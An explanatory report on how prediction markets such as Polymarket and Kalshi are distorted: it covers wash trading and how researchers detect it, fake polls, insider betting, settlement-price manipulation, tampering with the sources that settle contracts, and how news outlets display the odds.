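
The Romney bettor of 2012 lost $6.9 million on his trades. Wash traders can generate far more volume for almost nothing because they trade with themselves. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma et al., 2026) examined 67.7 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to October 2025 and estimated that about a quarter of the volume came from wash trades.

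### Ninety trades in half an hour

Polymarket accounts are called wallets, and one person can open as many as they like. On 16 November 2024, eleven days after the US election, three wallets named MAY20, MAY175 and MAY176 traded a contract on whether the Republican had won Pennsylvania by between 1.0% and 1.5%. A Yes share cost 1.7 cents and a No share cost 98.3 cents.

The wallet MAY20 bought 7,291 Yes shares while MAY175 took the other side and bought 7,291 No shares. Fourteen seconds later, MAY175 sold its No shares to MAY176, which sold them back twelve seconds later. MAY175 and MAY176 passed the same shares back and forth about 90 times in half an hour, always at 98.3 cents. Only two trades in the market during that time involved anyone else.

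Those 90 trades added about 656,000 shares, worth roughly $645,000, to the market's volume. The three wallets needed only about $14,500 because they passed the same shares and cash among themselves repeatedly. If one person controlled all three, that person held equal numbers of Yes and No shares throughout, so the result in Pennsylvania could not make or lose them money. The three wallets account for 57% of all shares ever traded in that market.

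The sequence ended when MAY176 tried to buy the shares from MAY175 again but instead bought 7,291 No shares from a stranger whose order got in first. This left both wallets holding No shares. MAY175 closed its position by trading with MAY20, and MAY176 later sold to other traders. Such interceptions are the main financial risk in wash trading, and they seem to cost little. About 200 wallets with names starting with MAY traded $113 million, almost entirely with each other, and lost a total of $57.86.

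### Motives and the law

When Sirolly and colleagues wrote, Polymarket charged no trading fees and did not check users' identities. A 0.1% fee would have cost the two MAY wallets about $645 in that half hour, eleven times what the whole group lost in a month.

The most likely reward was a free cryptocurrency token. Crypto companies sometimes launch a token with an airdrop, in which existing users receive units of it and the most active users may receive the most. Polymarket confirmed in October 2025 that it planned one, but by then traders had been betting on the possibility for at least a year. *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds* (Beyoud, 2025) reports that Allen Sirolly linked the peaks in wash trading to rumours about the token.

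Polymarket's way of counting volume made it even cheaper to inflate. The site counted every share traded as $1 of volume, whatever its price. A million shares at a tenth of a cent each cost $1,000 but appeared as $1 million of volume. One group of about 43,000 wallets traded 188 million shares in this way for only about $1 million.

US law has banned wash trading in derivatives since the Commodity Exchange Act of 1936. The CFTC defines it as making trades that appear to be purchases and sales but don't involve market risk or change the trader's position. The definition doesn't require the price to move. The ban would be difficult to enforce on Polymarket's main exchange because the wallets have no names attached. The exchange also formally barred US residents, but they could get around the restriction by disguising their location.

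### What the older methods miss

Researchers developed most detection methods on cryptocurrency exchanges. Many of those exchanges don't publish who traded with whom, so *Crypto wash trading* (Cong and colleagues, 2023) examined trade sizes instead. In many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30% start with the digit 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Human traders also favour round sizes, and very large trades become rarer at a fairly regular rate as size increases. The paper compared regulated and unregulated exchanges on all three patterns, and estimated that wash trades made up more than 70% of the volume the unregulated exchanges reported.

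This approach needs no information about accounts, but it can't identify which trades were fake. It also assumes that honest trades would look much the same on both kinds of exchange. A wash trader who copied the sizes of real trades could probably pass all three tests.

When records do show who traded with whom, researchers can look for closed loops. Victor and Weintraud (2021) search for groups of accounts in which a chain of sales leads from each account back to itself. They then look within each group for sets of trades that leave every account holding almost exactly what it started with. The back-and-forth trades between MAY175 and MAY176 are the simplest case.

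The search can miss a sequence that starts or ends with an outsider, or one in which an outsider intercepts a trade. In December 2024, for example, a wallet bought 95 shares from other traders in a Polymarket contract on US job growth. Sixteen linked wallets then passed the shares along a chain of 985 trades, and the last wallet sold them back to the market a day later. The original method also ignores loops unless they occur unusually often, but many wash-trading wallets on Polymarket form a given loop only once.

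Either method needs checking against trades known to be fake, which are rarely available. Aloosh and Li (2024) found some in leaked records from Mt. Gox, a defunct bitcoin exchange, where the same account sometimes appeared as both buyer and seller. These trades made up 1.4% of bitcoin volume from 2011 to 2013. Aloosh and Li used them to test the trade-size statistics, and found that loops involving several accounts added very little to the total.

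The Mt. Gox test is of limited help for Polymarket, which has blocked wallets from trading with themselves since April 2023. Wash traders there have to use several wallets, so a method that works well on single-account trades might miss most of their wash trades.

### Scoring wallets by their trading partners

Sirolly and colleagues look for wallets that usually close their positions and trade mostly with other wallets that do the same. Wash traders usually close their positions because they need the money back for the next round. Closing positions is not suspicious by itself. Two of the largest traders on Intrade in 2012 closed more than half of their positions within a second of opening them, but they were profiting from price differences, not faking volume.

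Each wallet's starting score is the share of its trading volume in markets where it closed a position at least once, so a wallet with 80% of its volume in such markets starts at 0.8. A position counts as closed when at least 99.5% of it is gone. This allows for wallets that keep a few shares, such as one that bought 30,128 shares with a partner and sold 30,125 of them.

The algorithm then updates the scores repeatedly until they settle at values that satisfy

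x = ½(x⁰ + Bx)

Here x is the list of final scores, x⁰ is the list of starting scores, and B is a table of the share of each wallet's volume traded with each other wallet. A wallet's final score is halfway between its starting score and the average final score of its trading partners, weighted by volume. The Polymarket scores settled after 12 rounds.

An invented example with four wallets shows the effect. A and B trade only with each other and always close their positions. M is an honest market maker. C represents many bettors who trade only with M and hold their shares until settlement. Half of these bettors buy Yes and half buy No, so M's position returns to zero. A, B and M therefore start with a score of 1, while the bettors start at 0.

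| Wallet | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M (market maker) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.67 |
| C (bettor) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.33 |

M's score falls to two thirds because its customers hold their shares. A and B keep each other's scores at 1. If a bettor like C intercepted 1% of A's volume, which can be enough to break a closed loop, A's score would fall only to about 0.996.

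Finally, the algorithm chooses a score threshold for each market, normally between 0.8 and 0.99, and flags a trade if both wallets score at or above it. To choose the threshold, it measures leakage at each possible value, which is the proportion of the flagged wallets' trading in that market that involves wallets it has not flagged. It picks the threshold with the least leakage. If leakage is above 10% at every threshold, it flags nothing in that market. In the invented example, any threshold in the range separates A and B from the others with no leakage.

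In the Pennsylvania market, nearly a third of the 453 wallets started with a score of at least 0.9. After three rounds, 14% still scored that high, but only five of those had traded with another wallet that did. The algorithm set the threshold at 0.915, which flagged those five, including the three MAY wallets, with leakage of about 2%.

### How common it was on Polymarket

| Period or subject | Share of volume flagged |
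|---|---|
| All trades, November 2022 to October 2025 | 24% |
| Peak week, December 2024 | nearly 60% |
| By May 2025 | under 5% |
| Early October 2025 | about 20% |
| Sports, all periods | 45% |
| Elections, all periods | 17% |
| Politics, all periods | 12% |
| Cryptocurrency prices, all periods | 3% |

The first version of the study, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025), gave the same estimates, and the January 2026 revision left them unchanged.

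The percentages are of shares traded, so a share costing a tenth of a cent counts as much as one costing 60 cents. Pairs of wallets that opened and closed positions with each other accounted for about 14.5% of both shares and dollars traded. But larger groups that bought and sold in staggered amounts accounted for 4.7% of shares and only 0.4% of dollars.

Wash trading was also very unevenly spread. The algorithm flagged no trades in more than 90% of markets, but nearly all trading in some of the biggest. In a contract on the Sacramento Kings winning the 2025 basketball championship, it attributed 93% of the volume to wash trades. Readers can therefore infer little about a particular contract from an average for sports or elections.

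A few operators may have done much of the wash trading. Sirolly and colleagues found 1,028 linked wallets, including the MAY group, that traded $407 million, almost all of it on sports, and lost $511. In the last week of October 2024, this network produced 70% of the dollar volume in Polymarket's sports markets. The researchers traced its money to one wallet, which had sent about $5,000 to each of six others.

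Simpler warning signs also appeared. By early January 2025, more than half of the wallets that had ever traded on Polymarket had made their first trade in the two months since the election. Open interest had not risen to match, and tens of thousands of the new wallets had names such as Veronica2nge and Winona9r1g.

### How far to trust the estimates

There is no list of known wash trades on Polymarket to test the algorithm against. Sirolly and colleagues chose two of its settings partly by checking that it flagged groups that looked suspicious in diagrams of who traded with whom. The diagrams are therefore weak evidence that the algorithm works. The total also depends on the threshold, since a fixed threshold of 0.99 for all markets would flag 18% of the volume and one of 0.9 would flag 29%.

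Information that the algorithm doesn't use provides better support. The researchers linked the wallets in the sports network through direct transfers of money, which suggest a common owner, and the algorithm flagged 99.9% of the trades within that network. The algorithm also doesn't use trading speed, but among wallets that had closed at least one position, 44% of those with high scores typically closed positions within a minute, compared with 6% of those with low scores. And with a threshold of 0.8 or more, it finds almost no wash trading before June 2024. If it often misclassified ordinary trading as wash trading, it should have flagged plenty then too.

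The method misses some schemes. The table shows how much of the trading within five suspicious groups the method flagged, along with the results from Victor and Weintraud's loop search, which the researchers adapted to catch loops that occur only once.

| Group | Wallets | Shares traded | Flagged by scoring | Flagged by loop search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAY | 200 | 117 million | 100% | 89% |
| Lander | 109,142 | 933 million | 93% | 0% |
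| Fantasy | 514 | 109 million | 94% | 6% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | 82 million | 9% | 72% |
| monasa | 1,816 | 21 million | 0% | 30% |

The TwoTrade wallets traded in groups of three. Two bought opposite sides of a bet, one of them sold its shares to the third, and the two wallets still holding shares then closed their positions together. Sometimes the last step failed and left a wallet holding shares until settlement, which lowered the group's scores to just below the usual thresholds. The main monasa wallet sold and bought back about 12,000 shares 280 times but always kept at least 3,000, so it never closed its position during the scheme.

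Across Polymarket, scoring caught 80.5% of the volume that the loop search flagged, but the loop search caught only 26.5% of the volume flagged by scoring. Using both would raise the overall estimate by less than two percentage points, because the loop search flags only about 8% of all volume and scoring already catches most of that.

The examples also show how people could evade detection now that the method is public. The sharp fall in mid-2025 may mean that Polymarket had curbed wash trading, or that wash traders had started to keep some of their shares or trade with more outsiders. Sirolly and colleagues can't tell which from their data.

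### Conflicting estimates

Estimates differ most for the 2024 presidential election. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by the crypto research firm Chaos Labs that about a third of the volume in that market was likely wash trading. Chaos Labs identified high-volume traders, removed those who seemed to be market makers, and examined the balance between the remaining traders' purchases and sales and how little they held relative to what they traded. Sirolly and colleagues flagged 0% of the trading in the Trump and Harris contracts.

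The algorithm flagged nothing because leakage was above 10% at every threshold, so the 0% doesn't show that nobody wash traded. This kind of failure is more likely in a busy market, where a wash trader's orders are more likely to meet a stranger's. Chaos Labs' method has the opposite weakness, because an honest trader who buys and sells quickly can look much like a wash trader. The true figure for the most quoted prediction market in history could be anywhere from close to zero to a third or more.

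*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, based on 6.4 million trades in 600 Polymarket markets. It flags a trade if a wallet trades with itself, or if the same two wallets trade again with their roles reversed within 128 blockchain blocks (four to five minutes). The median market had a wash share of 0.97%, and the highest had 22.2%.

The study presents these figures as a lower bound, since its rule can't detect schemes that involve several wallets. The median is also compatible with a total of 24%. In Sirolly and colleagues' data, the median market had no detected wash trading because the fake volume was concentrated in fewer than a tenth of markets. But the two studies still disagree about the extremes, with one finding at most 22% and the other well over 90%. Differences in their detection rules and choice of markets could both contribute.

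*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* suggests that wash trading is less rewarding in prediction markets than on token exchanges, which compete for places in rankings and often pay for trading volume. That is reasonable in general, but the prospect of an airdrop gave Polymarket's users a strong incentive to wash trade.

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses a simpler filter based on how concentrated each wallet's trading is. It squares the share of a wallet's volume that went to each trading partner and adds up the results. A wallet that trades with only one other scores 1, and a wallet that splits its volume evenly among ten scores 0.1. Wallets that scored at least 0.5 made up 17.7% of all wallets, but their purchases made up only 3.9% of the money spent. The flagged wallets probably include many beginners, because anyone who has bought once from a single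 seller also scores 1. The filter also misses groups that spread their trades among many wallets. With errors in both directions, 3.9% could be too high or too low as an estimate of wash trading.

Trades made after a race is over also add to volume, but they contribute nothing to a forecast that readers saw before the vote. In October 2026, *Wired* reported that people had traded more than $600 million in election contracts after the races ended, according to Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026). ReadWrite's *Polymarket Election Markets* (2026) connects these trades with suspicious activity. The MAY wallets were making such trades in November 2024, but some late trading is honest. Someone who holds winning shares may accept 99.5 cents today to avoid waiting for settlement.

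### What outsiders can know about Kalshi

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for Kalshi's event contracts. Its public trade records don't show which accounts traded, so outsiders can't score accounts or search for loops of trades between them. They can calculate the ratio of volume to open interest, which wash trading tends to raise, but busy sports weekends raise it too. Sirolly and colleagues attribute the 2025 spikes in Kalshi's ratio mostly to sports betting.

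In September 2026, users of the social network X accused Kalshi of inflating volume in a different product, crypto perpetuals, which track the price of a cryptocurrency and have no end date. Kalshi (2026) replied that its system blocks customers from trading with themselves, and that it bans collusion between customers and monitors for it. It also said that a market maker in the disputed trades had repeatedly lost money to hundreds of traders, whereas wash trades should leave neither side with a profit or loss.

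The profit argument is not conclusive. Two linked wallets on Polymarket bought opposite sides of a Mets-Yankees baseball game and held them to the end, so one made a large profit and the other lost the same amount. The argument holds only if the winners and losers have different owners and are not working together. Hundreds of customers with verified identities would be hard to fake, but only Kalshi and its regulators can check that they exist.

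Kalshi also argued that it pays market makers for keeping offers open, not for trading. That removes one motive for wash trading, but Kalshi was refunding all trading fees on perpetuals to firms that settle their own trades, which removes one of the usual costs. For event contracts, Sirolly and colleagues mention a Kalshi programme from September 2025 that did reward volume. It covered only trades priced between 3 and 97 cents, which rules out the cheapest way to produce fake volume. Kalshi also checks its customers' identities, which probably makes wash trading much riskier than on Polymarket, although the checks can't reveal a private agreement between two friends.

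### Do wash trades move the odds?

In a market with plenty of offers, wash trades have almost no direct effect on the odds. Two linked wallets that trade with each other leave everyone else's offers in place. If the best bid is 50 cents and the lowest offer is 52, they can trade repeatedly at 51 cents and Polymarket will still display the midpoint, 51%. All the trades between MAY175 and MAY176 took place at the same price. In other markets that Sirolly and colleagues examined, wash trading often sharply increased volume without significantly changing the price.

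They also found that for more than 96% of high-scoring wallets that closed positions, the price typically changed by less than a cent between opening and closing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many wash traders choose contracts that cost a fraction of a cent, whose prices have little room to move.

Thin markets are an exception, because Polymarket displays the last trade price when the spread is wider than 10 cents. Suppose the best bid is 40 cents, the lowest offer is 60 cents and the last trade was at 50 cents. Two wallets with the same owner could trade a few shares with each other at 59 cents, which would raise the displayed odds from 50% to 59%. Unlike the manipulators in earlier sections, the owner would have no losing position to sell, as long as no other trader filled the order first.

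Wash trades have produced misleading prices, though it isn't clear how often. In December 2024, a group of linked wallets traded a contract that had seen only two trades before, on whether Chop Robinson would win an American football award. Within 15 minutes, the wallets traded Yes at 5.1 cents, then at 1.6 cents, and then at 5.6 cents. A chart of trade prices would have shown Robinson's chances collapsing and recovering, although the wallets had closed all their positions by the end.

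The effect on volume figures is much larger. A contract on Nicolae Ciucă winning Romania's 2024 presidential election became the fifth-largest in Polymarket's history, with 326.5 million shares traded. Those shares cost only $2.6 million, and the algorithm flagged 98.5% of the volume. Without the flagged trades, about 5 million shares remain. During most of this trading, the contract was priced as if Ciucă had almost no chance, so the volume was no measure of how much thought or money went into the forecast.

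Fake volume can also draw attention to a contract. By default, Polymarket's homepage ranked markets by their volume over the previous 24 hours. Someone who bought a million shares at a tenth of a cent could add a million to the displayed volume each time the shares passed between two wallets. At the pace of the MAY wallets, that would add 90 million in half an hour, using about $2,000. The attention might bring in real traders who correct a wrong price, or newcomers who assume a popular contract's price must be right. Researchers don't seem to have measured which effect is stronger.

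People also often take high volume as a sign that a price reflects the views of a large crowd. A manipulator could buy enough shares to raise a price from 50% to 55%, then wash trade at 55% to make the new price look well supported. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders who put more trust in the market price undo less of a distortion. If fake volume increases that trust, it could make a manipulated price last longer, even though the wash trades themselves don't move it. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that anyone has done it successfully.

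Most of the known wash traders probably did not care about the odds. They favoured contracts on hopeless teams and candidates, where shares were cheap, and moved between hundreds or thousands of markets. Someone who wanted to look active before an airdrop would trade this way, but it would be an odd way to influence opinion about a particular event.

Sirolly and colleagues recommend relying more on open interest, which is harder to fake. Someone with two wallets can inflate it by buying Yes with one and No with the other, but each pair of shares ties up a dollar until the owner closes the position or the market settles. Adding $1 million to open interest therefore takes $1 million, while the MAY wallets needed only $14,500 to add $645,000 to volume and could have kept adding more by reusing the same money.

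## Moving the odds through false news or the settlement price

Wash traders and large bettors distort a market by trading in it. People can also distort it from outside, by changing what traders believe about an event or by changing the figure or decision that settles the contract. Neither method requires outspending the other traders. Traders who believe a false story move the price with their own money.

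### Rumours and a fake poll

Over the Labor Day weekend of 2025, people online speculated that President Trump was ill or dead after he had not appeared in public for several days. Fortune reported that the odds of Vice President Vance taking office by the end of the year rose to 15% on Kalshi. It attributes the rise to ordinary online rumours. Some rise was reasonable, because traders could not check on the president's health. For the same reason, a rumour can easily move the odds on such a contract.

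A clearer test came in August 2026, when an unknown firm called Median Strategies published three made-up election polls. One showed Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead of her challenger, and the others covered the races for governor in Wisconsin and Nevada. Bass promoted her result on social media, and the California Post reported it. *The New York Times* and the poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne left the polls out of their databases because the firm had not supplied basic information about its work. The firm then admitted the fraud to the *Los Angeles Times*, and *The Guardian* traced it to Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old.

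*What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that the price of a Yes contract on Bass on Kalshi rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes of the firm's post. On Polymarket, roughly twenty accounts bought thousands of contracts in her favour six minutes after the post, in a market where a typical trade that week had been under $10. The Wisconsin and Nevada polls had no visible effect on the odds.

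A Kalshi spokesman called election markets "a filter for misinformation" and said that they had barely reacted. The Los Angeles figures partly support him. If a trusted poll with the same numbers would have raised the price to 75 cents, a two-cent rise is consistent with traders giving this one about a one-in-six chance of being genuine. The Wisconsin result is weaker evidence. The fake poll there showed Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley, the eventual winner. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) notes that this fitted the general view that she was the favourite. A poll that matches what traders already think gives them little reason to trade, whether or not they believe it.

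Kalshi also cites its own study of the Los Angeles primary, which found that a trader's bet of more than $1 million on the Republican, Spencer Pratt, moved the odds for only nine seconds. This is a single case that Kalshi chose, and it involves a large bet rather than false news.

The polls may not have been an attempt to rig the markets. Prakash called them a social experiment and said that nobody involved had bet on the races. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) cites two people with knowledge of his Kalshi account, who said he had placed no bets on them. A Polymarket employee said he did not appear to have an account there, but the company's overseas exchange lets people trade anonymously, so this proves little. The small profit available is a better argument against a rigging attempt. Someone who bought 5,000 contracts at 63 cents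 and sold them at 65 would have made $100 before fees, and would have struggled to sell that many in such a quiet market. A trader could still have hoped for a bigger jump in the price.

Faking a poll might appeal more to a partisan than to a gambler. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that voters and donors now use the odds to judge how a candidate is doing, and quotes Sean Clegg, an adviser to California's governor, as saying that poll numbers move prediction markets. A fake poll that moved the market could therefore reach the same donor twice, once as a poll and once as a market price that seems to confirm it.

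### Betting on real polls before their release

Campaign staff sometimes see genuine polls before the public does. One staffer told NPR (2026) that it was "almost foolish not to bet" on such information, and that colleagues commonly did. NPR checked the staffer's bet against market data.

Like other trading on inside information, these bets usually make the odds more accurate. Suppose a poll due at noon will raise a price from 50 to 56 cents, and a staffer's purchases raise it to 54 cents at nine. Someone who quotes the odds at ten then gives readers a better forecast than they could get from public evidence alone. But staffers see their own campaign's polls, which may overstate the candidate's support, and a staffer who already holds contracts has a reason to leak only the favorable ones, which would mislead traders even if every published number were real.

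The platforms treat such bets as misconduct either way. Kalshi bars political staffers from betting on their own races and says it has blocked dozens who tried to trade on inside information. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed person familiar with the investigations, that Polymarket referred at least two of its midterm cases to the CFTC.

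It is unclear whether the trader whose Nebraska and Michigan Senate bets Abrams traced had seen unreleased polls. If so, the bets gave readers of the odds early access to real information. If not, the odds moved on one person's hunch, which turned out to be right. Nobody fed the market false information in either case.

### Moving the Bitcoin price that settles a bet

A trader may be able to change what a contract pays without changing other traders' minds. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu study a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at or above its price at the start. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. Until August 2026, the contract settled on a single reading from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Someone holding "up" contracts could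 buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price above its starting level and collect the payout.

Their model reduces this to three orders. First, somebody buys an up contract for 50 cents. Then an ordinary order to buy or sell the asset arrives, and the asset's market maker adjusts the price in case the order came from someone with information. The last order arrives just before settlement, and if the contract's buyer is a manipulator, she decides whether to place it herself.

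In an example from one of the paper's diagrams, the asset's true value is either $1 above or $1 below its starting price, and 30% of ordinary orders come from someone who knows which. The reading that settles the contract has a random error of up to 10 cents either way.

- If the first order is a purchase, the price rises by 30 cents. The up contract is certain to pay, so the manipulator does nothing.
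- If the first order is a sale, the price falls by 30 cents and the contract is certain to lose. By buying, the manipulator brings the price back to about 2.6 cents below its starting level, where the random error gives her contract a 37% chance of paying. The purchase costs her 27 cents more than the asset is worth on the available evidence, and the 37% chance of a dollar is worth 37 cents.

Across both cases, she makes about 5 cents per contract. She takes part in only about 4% of rounds because, if she took part more often, the asset's market maker would attribute most late purchases to her and would hardly raise the price.

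Ordinary bettors lose money even in rounds when the manipulator is absent. The asset's market maker can see that somebody bought an up contract, but not who, so it treats any late purchase as possible manipulation and raises the asset's price by less than it otherwise would. In this example, the contract's market maker still charges 50 cents for a contract that now pays out only 47% of the time, and it receives nearly three quarters of the ordinary bettors' loss.

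The model is too simple to predict real amounts of money, but it predicts that late trading should jump when the outcome is still open and that the price should move back afterwards, because the trades reflect no news. Dai and colleagues looked for this pattern on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the contract's launch on 12 February 2026. The table compares the last ten seconds of each window with the earlier part of the same window. "Near-even" contracts, about 6% of the total, are those priced between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end.

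| Binance, last ten seconds | Change since before the launch | Near-even contracts compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Net buying or selling | up 50% | 3.9 times as large |
| Size of the price move | up 15% | 1.7 times as large |
| Bids and offers near the current price | up 5% | 19% more |

About a quarter of the final price move reversed within ten seconds of settlement in near-even windows, and about a tenth reversed in the others. There was no such reversal before the launch.

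In the median window, people traded about 105,000 of the one-dollar contracts, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin changed hands on Binance. Even a betting market this small could disturb Bitcoin's price, because a manipulator only has to move the price in the last few seconds, and in half of all windows Bitcoin ended within 0.07% of where it started.

### Who made the money

The researchers then treated about 1,600 windows as manipulated, the tenth in which trading in the last ten seconds was most lopsided compared with earlier trading. When the late trading ran against a side that the contract's price had put at 90% to 100%, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. This is weaker evidence of manipulation than it looks, because a large late sale lowers the settlement price and causes upsets whatever the seller's motive.

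Binance's trade records don't identify accounts, so the researchers could not match Polymarket wallets to Bitcoin purchases. Instead, they identified likely manipulators by their gains in those 1,600 windows. In two months of trading on a single contract, 821 of about 243,000 wallets together made $8.2 million in the suspect windows and only broke even in the rest. Retail traders lost $7.6 million in the suspect windows, and market makers lost $0.6 million.

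Market makers might have bought and sold Bitcoin to hedge their bets, which would also cause a burst of late trading followed by a reversal. Dai and colleagues reply that a market maker has almost nothing to hedge once a contract is nearly decided, yet late trades reversed the expected outcome of many such contracts. They also argue that a hedger would build up a position gradually. This second argument is weaker for near-even contracts. A small move in Bitcoin's price can greatly change their value in the final seconds, so some of the late trading around them could well be hedging.

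### Longer windows and averaged prices

Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract followed the same settlement rule, but net trading in its last ten seconds rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price and no reversal. The model predicts a difference in this direction because, with more trading before settlement, the price has usually moved too far for one late order to matter. If 30% of orders are informed, as before, the chance that a last-moment purchase could matter falls from 50% after one ordinary order to 15% after ten and 3.5% after thirty.

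But the extra ten minutes probably don't explain the whole gap. Random price movements grow roughly with the square root of time, so Bitcoin is typically only about 1.7 times as far from its starting price after fifteen minutes as after five. The amount of money at stake may also have differed, or fewer people may have known the trick when the fifteen-minute contract was the main one available.

A change to the five-minute contract provides better evidence. Bloomberg reported on the first version of the study in July 2026, and two weeks later Polymarket announced that it would settle on an average price. From 14 August, the average covered the last 60 seconds. Raising Bitcoin's price by 0.06% for the last ten seconds now raises the settlement price by only 0.01%.

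The unusual late trading then largely disappeared, and the researchers found no sign that manipulators were spreading their purchases over the full minute. In the 79 days before the switch, 921 wallets made $7.4 million in suspect windows. In an equally long period afterwards, they made $8,000. Some of those wallets were probably just lucky, so their profits would have fallen somewhat anyway, but luck can't explain why the trading pattern on Binance faded as well.

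Other exchanges already use similar protections. CME's hourly contracts settle on the average price over the last 30 or 60 seconds, and Nasdaq's new yes-or-no options settle on the closing auction price, which pools many people's orders.

### Threats, an edited map and a disputed vote

Contracts on wars or the weather often depend on one report, map or sensor, rather than on an underlying market that traders could move. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent for The Times of Israel, wrote that Polymarket bettors had threatened to kill him unless he changed a report that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. They wanted him to write that air defences had intercepted the missile, which would have changed the result of their bet. He refused and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts.

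In November 2025, somebody edited the Institute for the Study of War's widely used map of Ukraine to show a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad. A Polymarket contract relied on that map, and people who had bet on the advance collected their winnings. The institute soon removed the edit and called it unauthorised, but did not mention betting. In April 2026, the French weather service filed a complaint about suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, after sudden jumps in its readings coincided with winning bets. The timing in both cases is suspicious but does not prove who was responsible.

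When someone disputes a result on Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA can vote on it, and people with more tokens get more votes. In March 2025 they settled a contract as if Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had not signed one. A single holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket said the outcome went against its users' expectations but refused to give refunds. Critics called the vote manipulation, but large holders also have an innocent reason to vote with the expected majority, because the system penalises voters on the losing side.

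### What the odds forecast when someone can move the settlement

A contract's price is a forecast of how it will settle. Suppose a town has a 10% chance of falling this month, and traders think that if it doesn't fall, there is a 20% chance the map will wrongly show that it has. The contract is then worth 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 28 cents. A journalist who reports a 28% chance that the town will fall is wrong, even though the traders have priced the contract correctly.

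If nobody expects the interference, the earlier odds are unaffected and only the payout changes.

| Method | Odds before the event | Payout | Risk for someone quoting the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| False news or a fake poll | Wrong while traders believe it | Normally correct | High |
| Betting on a genuine unreleased poll | Usually more accurate | Correct | Low |
| Moving an asset price at settlement | Little affected until the last seconds, unless traders expect it | Can be wrong | Low |
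| Pressing a source or swaying a vote | Wrong if traders expect it to work | Can be wrong | High if the result depends on one source or a few voters |

A wrong payout can also mislead people long after the event, because those who measure the accuracy of a platform's odds usually treat the settled result as the truth. A contract on Myrnohrad that settled Yes because of an unauthorised edit would count against the traders who had correctly thought the town would hold.

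## Which market moves reach the news

A distorted price has little effect on voters, donors or investors who never see it. Until late 2025, most people who didn't use the betting sites saw a price only if a reporter chose to quote it. Several large outlets have since agreed to show odds regularly.

### What the outlets agreed to show

CNN and Kalshi announced their deal on 2 December 2025. Kalshi says a live ticker of its odds will run during segments that use them, and that CNN's chief data analyst, Harry Enten, will lead the project. According to Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025), the deal covers politics, news, culture and weather. CNN pays no licence fee, but it can't work with any other supplier of prediction-market data.

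Two days later, CNBC signed an exclusive multi-year deal with Kalshi. Kalshi (2025) promised a ticker beside some CNBC segments from 2026, and a page on its own site for markets that CNBC selects. On 7 January 2026, Dow Jones and Polymarket announced an exclusive deal. It includes panels of odds on the home pages and market pages of *The Wall Street Journal* and its sister titles, some space in print, and a calendar of company earnings with the market's expectations.

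The date and scope of the Fox deal are less clear. Fox Corporation's *FOX to Integrate Kalshi Forecasts Across FOX News Media* (2026) is dated 7 April, while Kalshi (2026) dates nearly the same text 17 March. April seems more likely, because on 2 April the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) still described the companies as reportedly in talks. In its release, Fox promised odds for "key political, economic, weather and cultural storylines", but DeFi Rate's *Fox to Integrate Kalshi Forecasts Across Platforms, Excluding Politics* cites a source who said Fox would keep them out of its political coverage. Kalshi also said it would not have Fox air markets on war, terrorism, death or assassination, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fox partners with Kalshi to integrate betting forecasts in content*.

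Fox calls its deal with Kalshi a "sponsored integration", which suggests that Kalshi is paying. Vincent writes that the platforms generally pay the media companies, but CJR found that who pays whom, and how much, is largely undisclosed. CNBC has also invested in Kalshi, and it discloses this when it reports on the company.

The platforms gain viewers, and CJR argues that showing contracts on politics and economics beside a respected news brand also helps them look like financial exchanges. Most of their trading is on sport, and they are fighting US states in court over whether they are exchanges or gambling sites.

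Staff at *The New York Times* and its sports site, The Athletic, objected to a possible Kalshi deal in the NewsGuild's *New York Times and The Athletic workers demand company scrap Kalshi deal*. The Athletic did not go ahead with the deal, but a source told Front Office Sports that the union's letter had played no part in the decision. The Associated Press has an agreement to supply Kalshi with official election data, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi’s AP Deal Is a Credibility Win*.

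CNN has presented a Kalshi price on air as the "GOP Chance to Hold the House". In another segment, Enten praised betting odds without mentioning that people had bet only several hundred thousand dollars on the market he was discussing. *The New Yorker* pointed out the omission in a passage quoted in the blog post *CNN and CNBC promote gambling to make a cheap buck*. The total bet is a poor measure of how easily a price moves, but viewers had no other measure either.

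### Rules for reporters

Newsrooms have moved quickly to stop their staff from betting. ProPublica bans employees from wagering on news events, even ones they don't cover, and describes similar rules at NPR and *The New York Times*. These bans keep reporters from profiting from their own stories, but don't help them decide whether a market price is reliable enough to quote.

A press-reform group writing in The Intercept (2026) wants outlets to publish the terms of their deals with prediction markets and to forbid reporters from citing the markets as valid forecasts. Other proposals for stricter rules would let reporters quote odds with more explanation. Vincent is particularly worried about local newsrooms, because Kalshi now lists city races and ballot measures on which people have often traded only a few hundred dollars.

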